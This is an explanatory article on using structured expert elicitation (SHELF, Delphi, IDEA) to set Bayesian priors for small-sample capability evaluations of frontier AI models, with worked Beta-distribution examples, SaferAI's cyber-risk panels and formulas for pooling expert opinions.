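# Structured expert elicitation of priors on frontier model capabilities

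## What is a prior on a model's capability, and why fix it before testing?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades each attempt and reports how many the model solved. Developers and governments run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, partly to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or another serious crime. The tests are often short, which leaves real doubt about how capable the model is.

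Bayesian statistics deals with that doubt in two steps. Before any test data come in, the evaluator states a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. The evaluator then uses the test results to update the prior into a *posterior*. One possible source for the prior is *expert elicitation*, a formal process for turning people's judgements into probability distributions. Whether it is a good source for frontier models depends first on how much the prior affects the result, which varies widely from one test to another.

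### What the prior describes

Language models answer with some randomness, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ran a web-search agent repeatedly on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In a single run, the agent got 17 questions right, or 63%. Its average over many runs was closer to 54%, and their best estimate was that only six questions had a success rate above 90%. The quantity of interest is therefore a probability, the share of attempts the model would get right in the long run, and the score from a single run is a noisy estimate of it.

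A success rate must also refer to a set of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the test contains only some of the questions the evaluator could have picked. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's hacking skill, rather than its score on 20 particular puzzles, needs generalized accuracy. From here on, *capability level* means the model's true success rate on a defined set of tasks under stated test conditions.

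Expert elicitation draws probabilities out of people, but AI evaluators usually use "elicitation" to mean *capability elicitation*, the work of getting the best, or the most relevant, performance out of a model after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of many attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The same model therefore has different capability levels with and without them, so a prior needs to state the conditions it assumes.

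### Bayes' rule with twenty tasks

Suppose an evaluator is about to give a new model 20 hard tasks, and first asks a panel of experts what share of such tasks the model would solve in the long run. The panel's median is 0.30, and its 90% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.50. This hypothetical panel will serve as an example throughout.

To calculate with the panel's answer, the evaluator approximates it with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(6, 14) fits the panel's answer reasonably well. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable.

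Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a candidate success rate θ is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed results if θ were the true rate. For s tasks solved out of n:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s)

If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the model solves s of n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean (a + s)/(a + b + n). Kher and colleagues apply the same update to each prompt in a benchmark. The prior has the same effect as a + b earlier tasks, of which the model solved a. The total a + b is called the *prior weight*, and it is 20 tasks for the panel and 2 for the flat prior.

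| Test result | Posterior mean, flat Beta(1, 1) | Posterior mean, panel Beta(6, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 solved | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 120 of 200 solved | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0 of 20 solved | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0 of 200 solved | 0.005 | 0.027 |

In the first row, the panel's prior has the same weight as the test, so the posterior mean is halfway between the panel's 0.30 and the observed 0.60. In the second row, the prior counts as 20 tasks and the test has 200, so the choice of prior moves the estimate by less than three percentage points. The prior usually matters little when an evaluator has hundreds of independent tasks and the model solves some of them.

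The rows with no successes are different. After 20 failures out of 20, the flat prior leaves a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.13, while the panel's prior leaves a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.25. Even after 200 failures, the two means differ by a factor of five. This matters because the main purpose of testing a dangerous task may be to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 40 attempts. Statisticians' "neutral" priors also disagree here. Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard alternative to the flat prior, gives a mean of 0.024 after 20 failures, about half the flat prior's 0.045. Non-Bayesian methods have trouble here too. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Pass@k* that the usual large-sample intervals can collapse to zero width in small tests, and with no successes the formula gives 0 plus or minus 0.

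Short tests are also becoming harder to avoid. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the AI Security Institute, note that a single task in some agentic benchmarks (where the model acts over many steps with tools) can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They expect evaluations with fewer than 20 data points to become more common.

Running each task many times helps less than one might hope. In their GAIA data, models mostly passed or failed a given task on every attempt. If that is typical, ten runs of 20 tasks reveal a lot about those 20 tasks but not much more about the next one than a single run would, and the evaluator is still nearer the first row of the table than the second. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, likewise reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple binomial formula predicts, especially for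 agents. The table is best read as the best case for how informative the data are.

### Tasks, families and the overall level

The arithmetic so far treats all tasks as interchangeable, but they seldom are. A cybersecurity test might have some tasks on breaking into websites and others on breaking ciphers, and an AI model may be good at one and very bad at the other. A *hierarchical model* accounts for this by giving each task its own success rate. The rates of tasks in one family cluster around a family rate, and the family rates cluster around an overall level for the AI model. The analyst estimates all of these together, including how tightly the rates cluster.

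The practical effect is partial pooling. If a family has only three tasks, its own results are weak evidence, so the statistical model pulls its estimate towards the overall level. The estimate for a family with 300 tasks stays close to that family's own data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones and finds that it gives the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark when data are scarce. The approach's estimates of how much a model gained from extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters, the best-known alternative that also accounts for grouping.

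However, the analyst now needs several priors. One is for the overall level, which resembles the panel's 0.30. Another, often overlooked, is for the spread between families. Analysts usually state both on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0 corresponds to a success rate of 50%.

In their first worked example, Luettgau and colleagues test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding and reasoning, and give the spread between the two domains a HalfNormal(0.1) prior. This strong assumption makes a spread above 0.2 on the log-odds scale improbable, so scores near 0.5 should differ by only a few percentage points between domains. The model scored 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The prior did no visible harm because, with 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, the estimates stayed close to the raw averages.

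With small families, the same assumption would largely determine the estimates. For example, a model might solve 2 of ten tasks in one family and 8 of ten in another, with the overall level at 50%. If the analyst fixes the spread at 0.1, the estimated family rates are about 0.49 and 0.51. With a spread of 1, they are about 0.3 and 0.7. The assumption matters even more for a third family that nobody has tested, where a spread of 0.1 implies a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.55 for the success rate and a spread of 1 implies 0.12 to 0.88. More tasks in the first two families would settle their rates, but the analyst would still have only one difference from which to judge how much families vary. With 15 families, the analyst could estimate that variation from the data, but with two or three the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

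### Why the prior has to come first

If an analyst chooses the prior after a test has finished, that choice can decide the conclusion. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because the formulas work the same way whenever the prior is chosen.

Suppose a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards if the model's success rate on the 20 hard tasks is probably above 0.50. The model solves 12. The probability that its true rate exceeds 0.50 is 81% under the flat prior and 26% under the panel's prior, so only the flat prior triggers the safeguards. Either prior would look respectable in a report, so an analyst choosing between them after the test could choose the one that gives the preferred decision. (With 120 of 200 solved, both probabilities are above 98% and the choice would not affect the decision.) The result could sway even an honest analyst, because someone who has just watched a model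 solve 12 tasks will find it hard to believe that 0.30 ever seemed a sensible guess.

A second problem is double counting. Suppose an analyst sees a model succeed on 12 of 20 tasks and then decides that Beta(12, 8) expresses what "everyone expected". The posterior mean will be 0.60, the same as the observed success rate, but the posterior will be as narrow as if the model had attempted 40 tasks, because the same 20 results were counted twice.

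Luettgau and colleagues concede that the choice of prior gives researchers leeway, but reply that the choice is at least explicit, so others can criticise it. That is a fair answer to the charge of hidden assumptions, but it does less to address the problem of timing. A reader of the finished paper can judge whether the prior is plausible, but cannot tell when the analyst chose it. *Pre-specification* here means making a dated record of the prior before the test, which can show when it was chosen.

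*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even the draft reports, before they start setting up the model to be tested. The definition doesn't include priors, but in a Bayesian analysis of a short test the prior can matter as much as the scoring rule, so it would be odd to register only the scoring rule.

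Fixing the prior beforehand also matters for tests that stop early. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, software from the AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough. In nine validation settings, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. Checking the data repeatedly and stopping when they look good is a well-known way to invalidate a conventional significance test. A Bayesian posterior remains valid because it depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the data, whatever rule ended the test. But this argument requires the analyst to have fixed the prior beforehand, and one component of optstop doesn't meet that condition. For single tasks, the software sets the prior from the results so far, which Pilditch acknowledges is "not a prior in the strict Bayesian sense". He argues that its influence fades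 quickly as attempts accumulate, and he keeps a fixed prior for the group-level decisions that matter most.

### What evaluators do now

Most evaluators use no prior. NIST says the family of statistical models that includes hierarchical ones is not yet common among AI evaluators, and *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* calls hierarchical models "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". Sometimes the omission is deliberate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small-sample evaluations, adopts a frequentist approach, which needs no prior, though it acknowledges that one of its recommendations for intervals counts as evidence for Bayesian methods.

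Researchers who use Bayesian methods mostly choose a prior that contains as little information as possible. Hariri and colleagues use a uniform prior by default. They prove that ranking models with this prior gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, so its only effect on a leaderboard is to add an uncertainty interval to each score. They also think priors based on results for related models could help, which a later section covers.

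Luettgau and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, since evaluators usually know something from earlier models and from the difficulty of the tasks. They recommend a "mildly informative" prior and a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates test results from the prior and checks whether they are plausible. In the running example, the flat prior makes all 21 possible scores from 0 to 20 equally likely, so it gives a 43% chance of 12 or more solved, while the panel's prior gives about 3.5%. If the experts find 3.5% absurdly low, they learn before the test that their interval was too narrow.

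The mildly informative priors used in practice are still generic. For the overall level, the first example in HiBayES uses a Normal(0, 1) distribution on the log-odds scale plus a little extra spread, and optstop uses Normal(0, 1.5), which puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 0.05 and 0.95. Both centre on 50% whatever the model or benchmark. If all tasks share one success rate, these priors carry the weight of roughly four and three tasks respectively, much closer to the flat prior's two than to the panel's 20. For the spread between tasks, optstop defaults to an Exponential(1) distribution, far looser than the HalfNormal(0.1) that HiBayES puts on the spread between domains. These two priors apply to different levels of the hierarchy, so they do not contradict each other, but the gap between them suggests that there is little settled practice.

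### Stopping at the default, or asking experts

There is a strong case for stopping at a default prior. It takes no extra work, every evaluator can use the same one, and nobody with a stake in the result can shape it. A poor fit also does limited damage. Pilditch estimates that when performance is moderate, the data outweigh a badly placed optstop prior within about 10 to 20 items, which is a small share of a 200-item benchmark like those in his validation runs. He also addresses the greater risk near zero without relying on anyone's beliefs about the model. When estimated performance falls below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop, so the test runs longer and a rare success is more likely to turn up.

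But 10 to 20 items is the entire test in the running example, and an evaluator with 20 expensive tasks cannot extend it. A default prior centred on 50% also assumes that the model will solve about half the tasks. Few people in the field would agree with that if asked directly about a set of tasks that no earlier model has solved.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a version of this objection in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They criticise HiBayES for relying on non-informative priors and excluding what users already know. "Non-informative" is not quite the right label, since Luettgau and colleagues argue against such priors and their framework allows an analyst to enter a sharper one. But the underlying complaint stands, because the priors in the worked examples contain no knowledge about the particular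 model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also accept that any single informative prior will be controversial, so they compute results for a set of priors and report the range.

A panel can provide information where the test itself provides little. Whether this improves the estimate depends on how good the panel is, and we can calculate how good it has to be in the running example. Judged by the average squared error of the posterior mean in a 20-task test, the panel's prior does better than the flat one when the model's true success rate is between about 0.16 and 0.47, and worse outside that range. Using the panel's prior instead of the flat one reduces the typical error from about 0.10 to 0.05 if the true rate is 0.30, but raises it from 0.10 to 0.16 if the true rate is 0.60. The range where the panel's prior does better is almost the same as the panel's own 90% interval, so in a test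 of this size the prior is worth using if the panel's intervals contain the truth about as often as the panel says they do. If they contain it only half the time, the evaluator may well be better off with the flat prior.

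## How do SHELF, Delphi and the IDEA protocol turn opinions into a distribution?

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities people state match how often they turn out to be right. Without help, most people are poorly calibrated, typically because they are overconfident. For example, experts give 90% intervals that contain the truth much less than 90% of the time.

Three widely used protocols are meant to correct this. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts judge privately, then meet and agree on one distribution. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer, read the group's answers and reasons, and revise. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has a discussion like SHELF's, but each expert then revises alone and an analyst combines the answers by formula.

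### Errors in individual and group judgement

Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting too little. An expert who has just read that the last model solved 10% of similar tasks may settle on 15% for the new one, whatever else they know. Availability means judging something probable because examples come easily to mind, so a striking recent demonstration can push an estimate up. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a task-force report on health-care decisions, describes both, as well as motivational biases, which arise when an expert has a stake in the answer.

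Putting experts in a room creates further problems, because people defer to whoever is senior or loud, and neither seniority nor confidence seems to be a sign of accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research from many fields in which experience, self-rating and peer recommendation did not predict good judgement under uncertainty. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

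In all three protocols, experts write down their own answers before they hear anyone else's. They also give their lowest and highest plausible values before their central estimate, so that the central estimate can't become an anchor.

### SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley released the first version of SHELF in 2008 as a free package of documents, templates and software. O'Hagan writes on the project's web page, *SHELF*, that an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent session, though most people would benefit from a course.

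*Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) goes through the steps for factory inspection, where the unknown is the share of defective items. This share is similar to a model's success rate, since both are proportions that an analyst will update with a small sample.

Before the meeting, the facilitator asks every expert for relevant evidence and sends the whole dossier to all of them, which reduces availability bias. For an AI test, the dossier might contain earlier models' scores, the time humans need for each task, and the tools the model will have. The experts then practise estimating quantities unrelated to the subject, such as how many medals a country will win at a future event.

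Next, each expert privately gives a lower and an upper plausible limit. The facilitator asks how surprised they would be if the truth fell outside these limits, and they widen the limits until they would be very surprised. Each expert then gives a median, which the facilitator tests by asking whether they would rather bet that the truth is above or below it. An expert who prefers one side needs to move the median. The expert then chooses quartiles that divide each half in two, so that they consider all four resulting ranges equally probable.

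Experts who find quartiles awkward can use chips instead. The facilitator divides the scale into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and the expert spreads 20 chips, each worth 5% of the probability, across the bins. Soares and colleagues suggest that such methods may suit people with little statistical training.

The software then fits a curve. If F is the curve's cumulative probability, it looks for the parameters a and b that minimise

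Σ [F(xᵢ; a, b) − pᵢ]²

where the xᵢ are the expert's three values and the pᵢ are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Suppose three experts judge the success rate in the running example, the test of 20 hard tasks. Beta curves with whole-number parameters fit their answers well:

| Expert | Plausible limits | Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Fitted curve | 90% interval from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
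| A | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 | Beta(3, 15) | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 to 0.55 | 0.24, 0.30, 0.35 | Beta(9, 21) | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| C | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0.37, 0.45, 0.52 | Beta(9, 11) | 0.27 to 0.63 |

For Expert A, the curve puts 24% of the probability below 0.10, 48% below 0.15 and 76% below 0.22, against targets of 25%, 50% and 75%.

The facilitator shows each expert the fitted curve and reads out values they didn't give, such as the 95th percentile. If these look wrong to the expert, they go back a step. Reading back the median would have exposed an error in Hicks and colleagues' own example. Their analyst expects a median of 13 defective items per 1,000, or 0.013. The printed curve is Beta(0.80, 3.65) on a scale from 0 to 1, and its median is 0.13, ten times too high. The parameters match the analyst's answers only on a scale that stops at 0.1, but the sample-size calculation uses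 them on the full scale.

The experts now see each other's answers for the first time. In the example, the middle halves of A's and C's distributions don't overlap. They might learn from the discussion that A imagined a single attempt with basic tools, while C imagined a well-built agent with several attempts. Once the facilitator restates the test conditions, part of the disagreement disappears.

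The facilitator then asks the group to agree on one distribution that represents what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts' own beliefs can still differ. Suppose they settle on a median of 0.30 and quartiles of 0.23 and 0.37. Beta(6, 14) matches all three to within a percentage point and gives a 90% interval of 0.15 to 0.48. The experts would put the upper end nearer 0.50 but accept the curve, which becomes the prior in the running example.

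If the analyst had averaged the three private curves instead of using the agreed one, the 90% interval would have been about 0.08 to 0.57, and the prior would have carried as much weight as about 9 tasks rather than 20. The extra weight is justified if the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding or brought out new evidence, but not if A just gave in. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods can produce artificially narrow distributions. They note that the impartial observer is meant to prevent this, but that preventing it takes an experienced facilitator.

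### Delphi

Delphi does without a meeting: an organiser sends experts the questions, collects their answers and reasons, circulates a summary without names, and asks them to revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which runs the method with language models, lists Delphi's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

In classic Delphi, the rounds continue until the group converges, but convergence has no settled definition. Soares and colleagues report that studies of single values have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. An organiser who wants consensus can therefore keep adding rounds until the group reaches it, or set a lower threshold.

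The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem. The experts give probability distributions instead of single numbers, the organiser fixes the number of rounds beforehand, and an analyst averages the final distributions with equal weights. In an example from Soares and colleagues, three melanoma specialists estimated how often a certain mutated form of the cancer spreads. They answered privately, read each other's anonymous judgements and reasons, and answered again. The researchers then averaged the results.

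In the second round, expert A might read an anonymous comment that an earlier model had already solved two similar tasks with better tools, and raise their median from 0.15 to 0.22. Expert C might read that those two tasks were unusually easy and lower their median from 0.45 to 0.40. Expert B might change nothing. The analyst averages the three revised curves, so the experts' remaining disagreement widens the prior.

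Delphi participants don't know whose opinions they are reading, so seniority doesn't influence them. The method also works for very large groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. But people drop out between rounds (214 of the 272 finished all three), and experts who can only exchange written comments may take longer to notice that they have interpreted a question differently from one another.

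### IDEA

IDEA keeps the discussion but doesn't require the experts to agree. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) is its manual. The experts investigate the question, and each gives a private answer. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, which can be held by video or email. Afterward, each expert gives a second private answer, and the analyst combines the second answers.

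IDEA's best-known feature is its four-step question. For a success rate, the facilitator would ask:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

In earlier research that Hemming, Walshe and colleagues cite, people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the researchers demanded, say, a 90% interval. But the intervals then have different meanings, so the analyst rescales them to a common level by stretching or shrinking each side:

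new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (common level / stated confidence)

The upper limit works the same way. Suppose our three experts still disagree after the discussion, and the analyst rescales their answers to 90%:

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Rescaled 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 70% | 0.02 to 0.34 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.19 to 0.41 |
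| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.16 to 0.46 |

The result is close to the SHELF panel's, but averaging the limits has a serious weakness. The group's interval is only as wide as the average expert's, however far apart the experts are. If C moved every answer up by 0.20, the group's interval would shift upwards but not widen. Other formulas give a wider interval when experts disagree, and the next section compares them.

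The four answers also don't amount to a full distribution, as Hemming, Walshe and colleagues point out. Experts aren't told whether a "best guess" is a mean, a median or the most probable value, or how to divide the probability outside their range between the two ends. The meaning of "best guess" hardly matters for a distribution like Beta(6, 14), where all three values lie between 0.28 and 0.30. It matters a lot near zero, where an expert whose beliefs match Beta(1, 19) could truthfully answer 0 (the most probable value), 0.04 (the median) or 0.05 (the mean). An evaluator using IDEA should therefore ask for the median when eliciting priors on dangerous tasks that a model may almost never solve.

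### What each protocol gains and loses

| | SHELF | Delphi (food-safety version) | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Up to about 6 | Can be very large | About 6 to 12 |
| Time | A workshop with everyone present, plus training | Written rounds, often over weeks | Two private rounds with a discussion between them |
| Anonymity | Little in the room, though the written record usually omits names | Full | Estimates are anonymous, but a live discussion is not |
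| Group pressure | Highest, and the facilitator has to manage it | Lowest | Some in the discussion, but final answers are private |
| Record | Private judgements, notes of the discussion, agreed curve | Written answers and reasons from each round | Both rounds of estimates, with reasons |

For an evaluator who wants to register a prior, a record of how it was elicited may matter as much as its accuracy. SHELF, Delphi and the IDEA protocol can all provide a good record, but organisers often don't publish it. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service. Of these, 23 used expert elicitation in some form, but only four gave specific detail about the method.

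### Does discussion make the answers better?

Testing the IDEA protocol requires questions whose answers will become known later. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues wrote 14 about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish a diver would count at a certain reef and how warm the water would be. They invited 305 people, and 76 completed the first round. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups, which discussed the answers by email for ten days. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 45 changed at least one estimate. The exercise took about five weeks.

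Measurements later became available for all but one of the questions, and the groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual judgements. Revision after discussion improved both individual and group judgements, though not every change helped. The researchers found no clear link between performance and professional background.

Some of the gain came from correcting simple mistakes. One participant predicted 60 starfish per two-minute tow, apparently confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover, and revised this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, and the facilitator reworded them between rounds.

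This is good evidence for averaging several people's estimates and letting them revise. It is weaker evidence for discussion itself, because every group had a discussion, and people who reviewed their answers alone two weeks later might have caught some of the same mistakes. The result may also not carry over to frontier models, because the reef has years of monitoring data and a new model may differ a lot from anything the experts have seen.

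There is less evidence on whether experts should then agree on one distribution or have a formula combine their judgements, and the question isn't settled. Hicks and colleagues cite one comparison, by Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2021), in which SHELF's agreed distributions could do better than mathematical combinations, including Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions.

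The advice from health care is mixed too. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares 16 guides to structured expert elicitation published between 1990 and 2018. Four recommend combining judgements by formula, two recommend agreement among the experts, and most of the others leave the choice open. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation*, from a project to write one for British health-care decisions, found it unclear whether any existing guide was suitable. In the resulting protocol, named after the Medical Research Council, experts answer alone and are weighted equally.

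Soares and colleagues match the protocols to situations rather than ranking them. For new technologies with little evidence, they suggest SHELF or another consensus method, since experts can learn from each other. They think consensus methods may be less appropriate when the purpose is to decide on further research, because these methods can hide real differences between experts. A capability prior fits both descriptions because the model is new and the panel's answer is only the starting point for a test. A sensible compromise is to hold the SHELF discussion and then have each expert privately record a distribution, so the analyst can see how much of the prior's narrowness comes from reaching agreement.

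### SaferAI's panels on AI and cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have run two IDEA-style panels on AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. Seven, including one of the paper's authors, answered every question.

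The panel considered a criminal group trying to create malware for an attack on a large company. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, and showed them five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench, ordered by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss in two groups, and two and a half to revise. They gave single probabilities rather than the four-step intervals.

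These are the ranges of the revised estimates in each group:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours 3 minutes) | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours 4 minutes) | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF (5 hours 30 minutes) | 70–75% | 38% |

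By the last puzzle, the members of each group agreed closely, but the groups were more than 30 percentage points apart. Group A had come to think that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B had decided that solving puzzles shows little about real attacks, which are messier. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen a confident panel and no sign of the other view.

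The discussion clearly had some influence. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues at 55% and 60%. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had changed what they thought the question was about. But Group A's members already gave higher estimates than Group B's on the second puzzle before discussing it, and the results include only five people's answers to the last puzzle, so part of the gap may be due to who was in each group.

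Murray and colleagues excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question. Experts asked how good the target's defences were and how long the criminals had. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or just once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. All of these problems could affect a panel on capability levels, and most come from the wording of the question rather than the protocol.

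*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers changed the procedure for the second panel. "Can solve" now meant succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The experts received training in forecasting, including simple calibration exercises, and answered the full four-step question in their own time. In a workshop between the two rounds, superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, questioned the experts' reasoning.

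For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In each round, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten parts of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business at five levels of AI capability. The methodology paper estimates that one such scenario takes up to a month of part-time work.

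The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. That is mildly encouraging for capability priors, since a success rate is also a probability, but the researchers note that the spread could be smaller only because probabilities can't exceed 1. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave an estimate a third of its size. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels.

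Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts further from the group's average gave wider intervals, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between distance from the average and interval width ranged from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38. Experts evidently varied in how much they took disagreement as a reason for doubt. None of this measures calibration, because nobody knows the true answers and the whole group could be wrong.

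In a small side experiment, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified, and warned him that some might be false. He objected to all three. They had changed one of them from an original estimate of 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. One case can't show whether the remaining ten-point difference was anchoring or his honest opinion, but the possibility of anchoring is a reason not to show a panel any suggested answer in advance.

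The experts on both panels assumed a certain benchmark result and estimated what it would mean for crime, so neither panel produced a prior on a model's capability. A capability prior is an estimate of the benchmark result itself, made before anyone knows it. The two kinds of estimate can be combined. SaferAI's statistical model takes the benchmark score as an input, and Murray and colleagues note that an analyst could enter a distribution there to express uncertainty about capability. For their main results they entered fixed levels instead, one for the best models of the time and one for a model that reliably solves the benchmark's tasks.

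## How can separate judgements be combined by formula?

A Delphi study or an IDEA panel ends with one distribution from each expert, but the evaluator needs a single prior. An analyst therefore has to pick a formula to combine them, and the formulas differ mainly in how much they widen the prior when the experts disagree.

### Four pooling formulas

Suppose expert i has a density fᵢ(θ) for the success rate θ and a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1, so n equally weighted experts each have weight 1/n.

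The *linear pool* averages the densities:

f(θ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies them, raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(θ) ∝ Π fᵢ(θ)^wᵢ

*Quantile averaging* works on the experts' percentiles. If expert i thinks there is a probability p that θ lies below Qᵢ(p), the combined value is

Q(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p)

One method averages the experts' values at each percentile, so the combined 95th percentile is the average of their 95th percentiles. The *median* method instead takes the middle value at each percentile.

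To see how much the choice matters, suppose two experts state normal distributions on the log-odds scale, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first expert's mean is −1.4, a success rate of about 0.20, with a 90% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The second expert's mean is 0.4, a success rate of about 0.60, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74. With equal weights, the formulas give:

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool or quantile averaging |
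|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two humps, near 0.20 and 0.60 | One hump, near 0.38 |
| Standard deviation (log-odds) | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 90% interval for the success rate | 0.13 to 0.71 | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| Posterior mean after 12 of 20 tasks solved | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The linear pool's variance is the sum of 0.4², from each expert's own uncertainty, and 0.9², from the distance between each expert's mean and the midpoint of −0.5. The total is 0.97, which gives a standard deviation of 0.98. Quantile averaging leaves out the second term. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives a normal distribution with the average mean and the average standard deviation.

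Each formula implies a view of why the experts disagree. The linear pool suits cases where one expert is about right but nobody knows which. The other two formulas suit cases where both experts' errors roughly cancel out, so that the truth lies in between. That is a strong assumption here, because the averaged prior gives a 90% chance to the range from 0.24 to 0.54, while each expert gives it only 27%. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a starker example, in which one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1, another's is 10 to 11, and quantile averaging produces 5 to 6, which lies outside both experts' intervals.

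With the linear pool, test results also shift weight toward the expert whose prior better predicted them. After 12 successes in 20 tasks, the second expert, who expected a success rate of 0.60, has about 99% of the weight. The averaged prior doesn't keep the experts' expectations separate, and its estimate reaches only 0.48.

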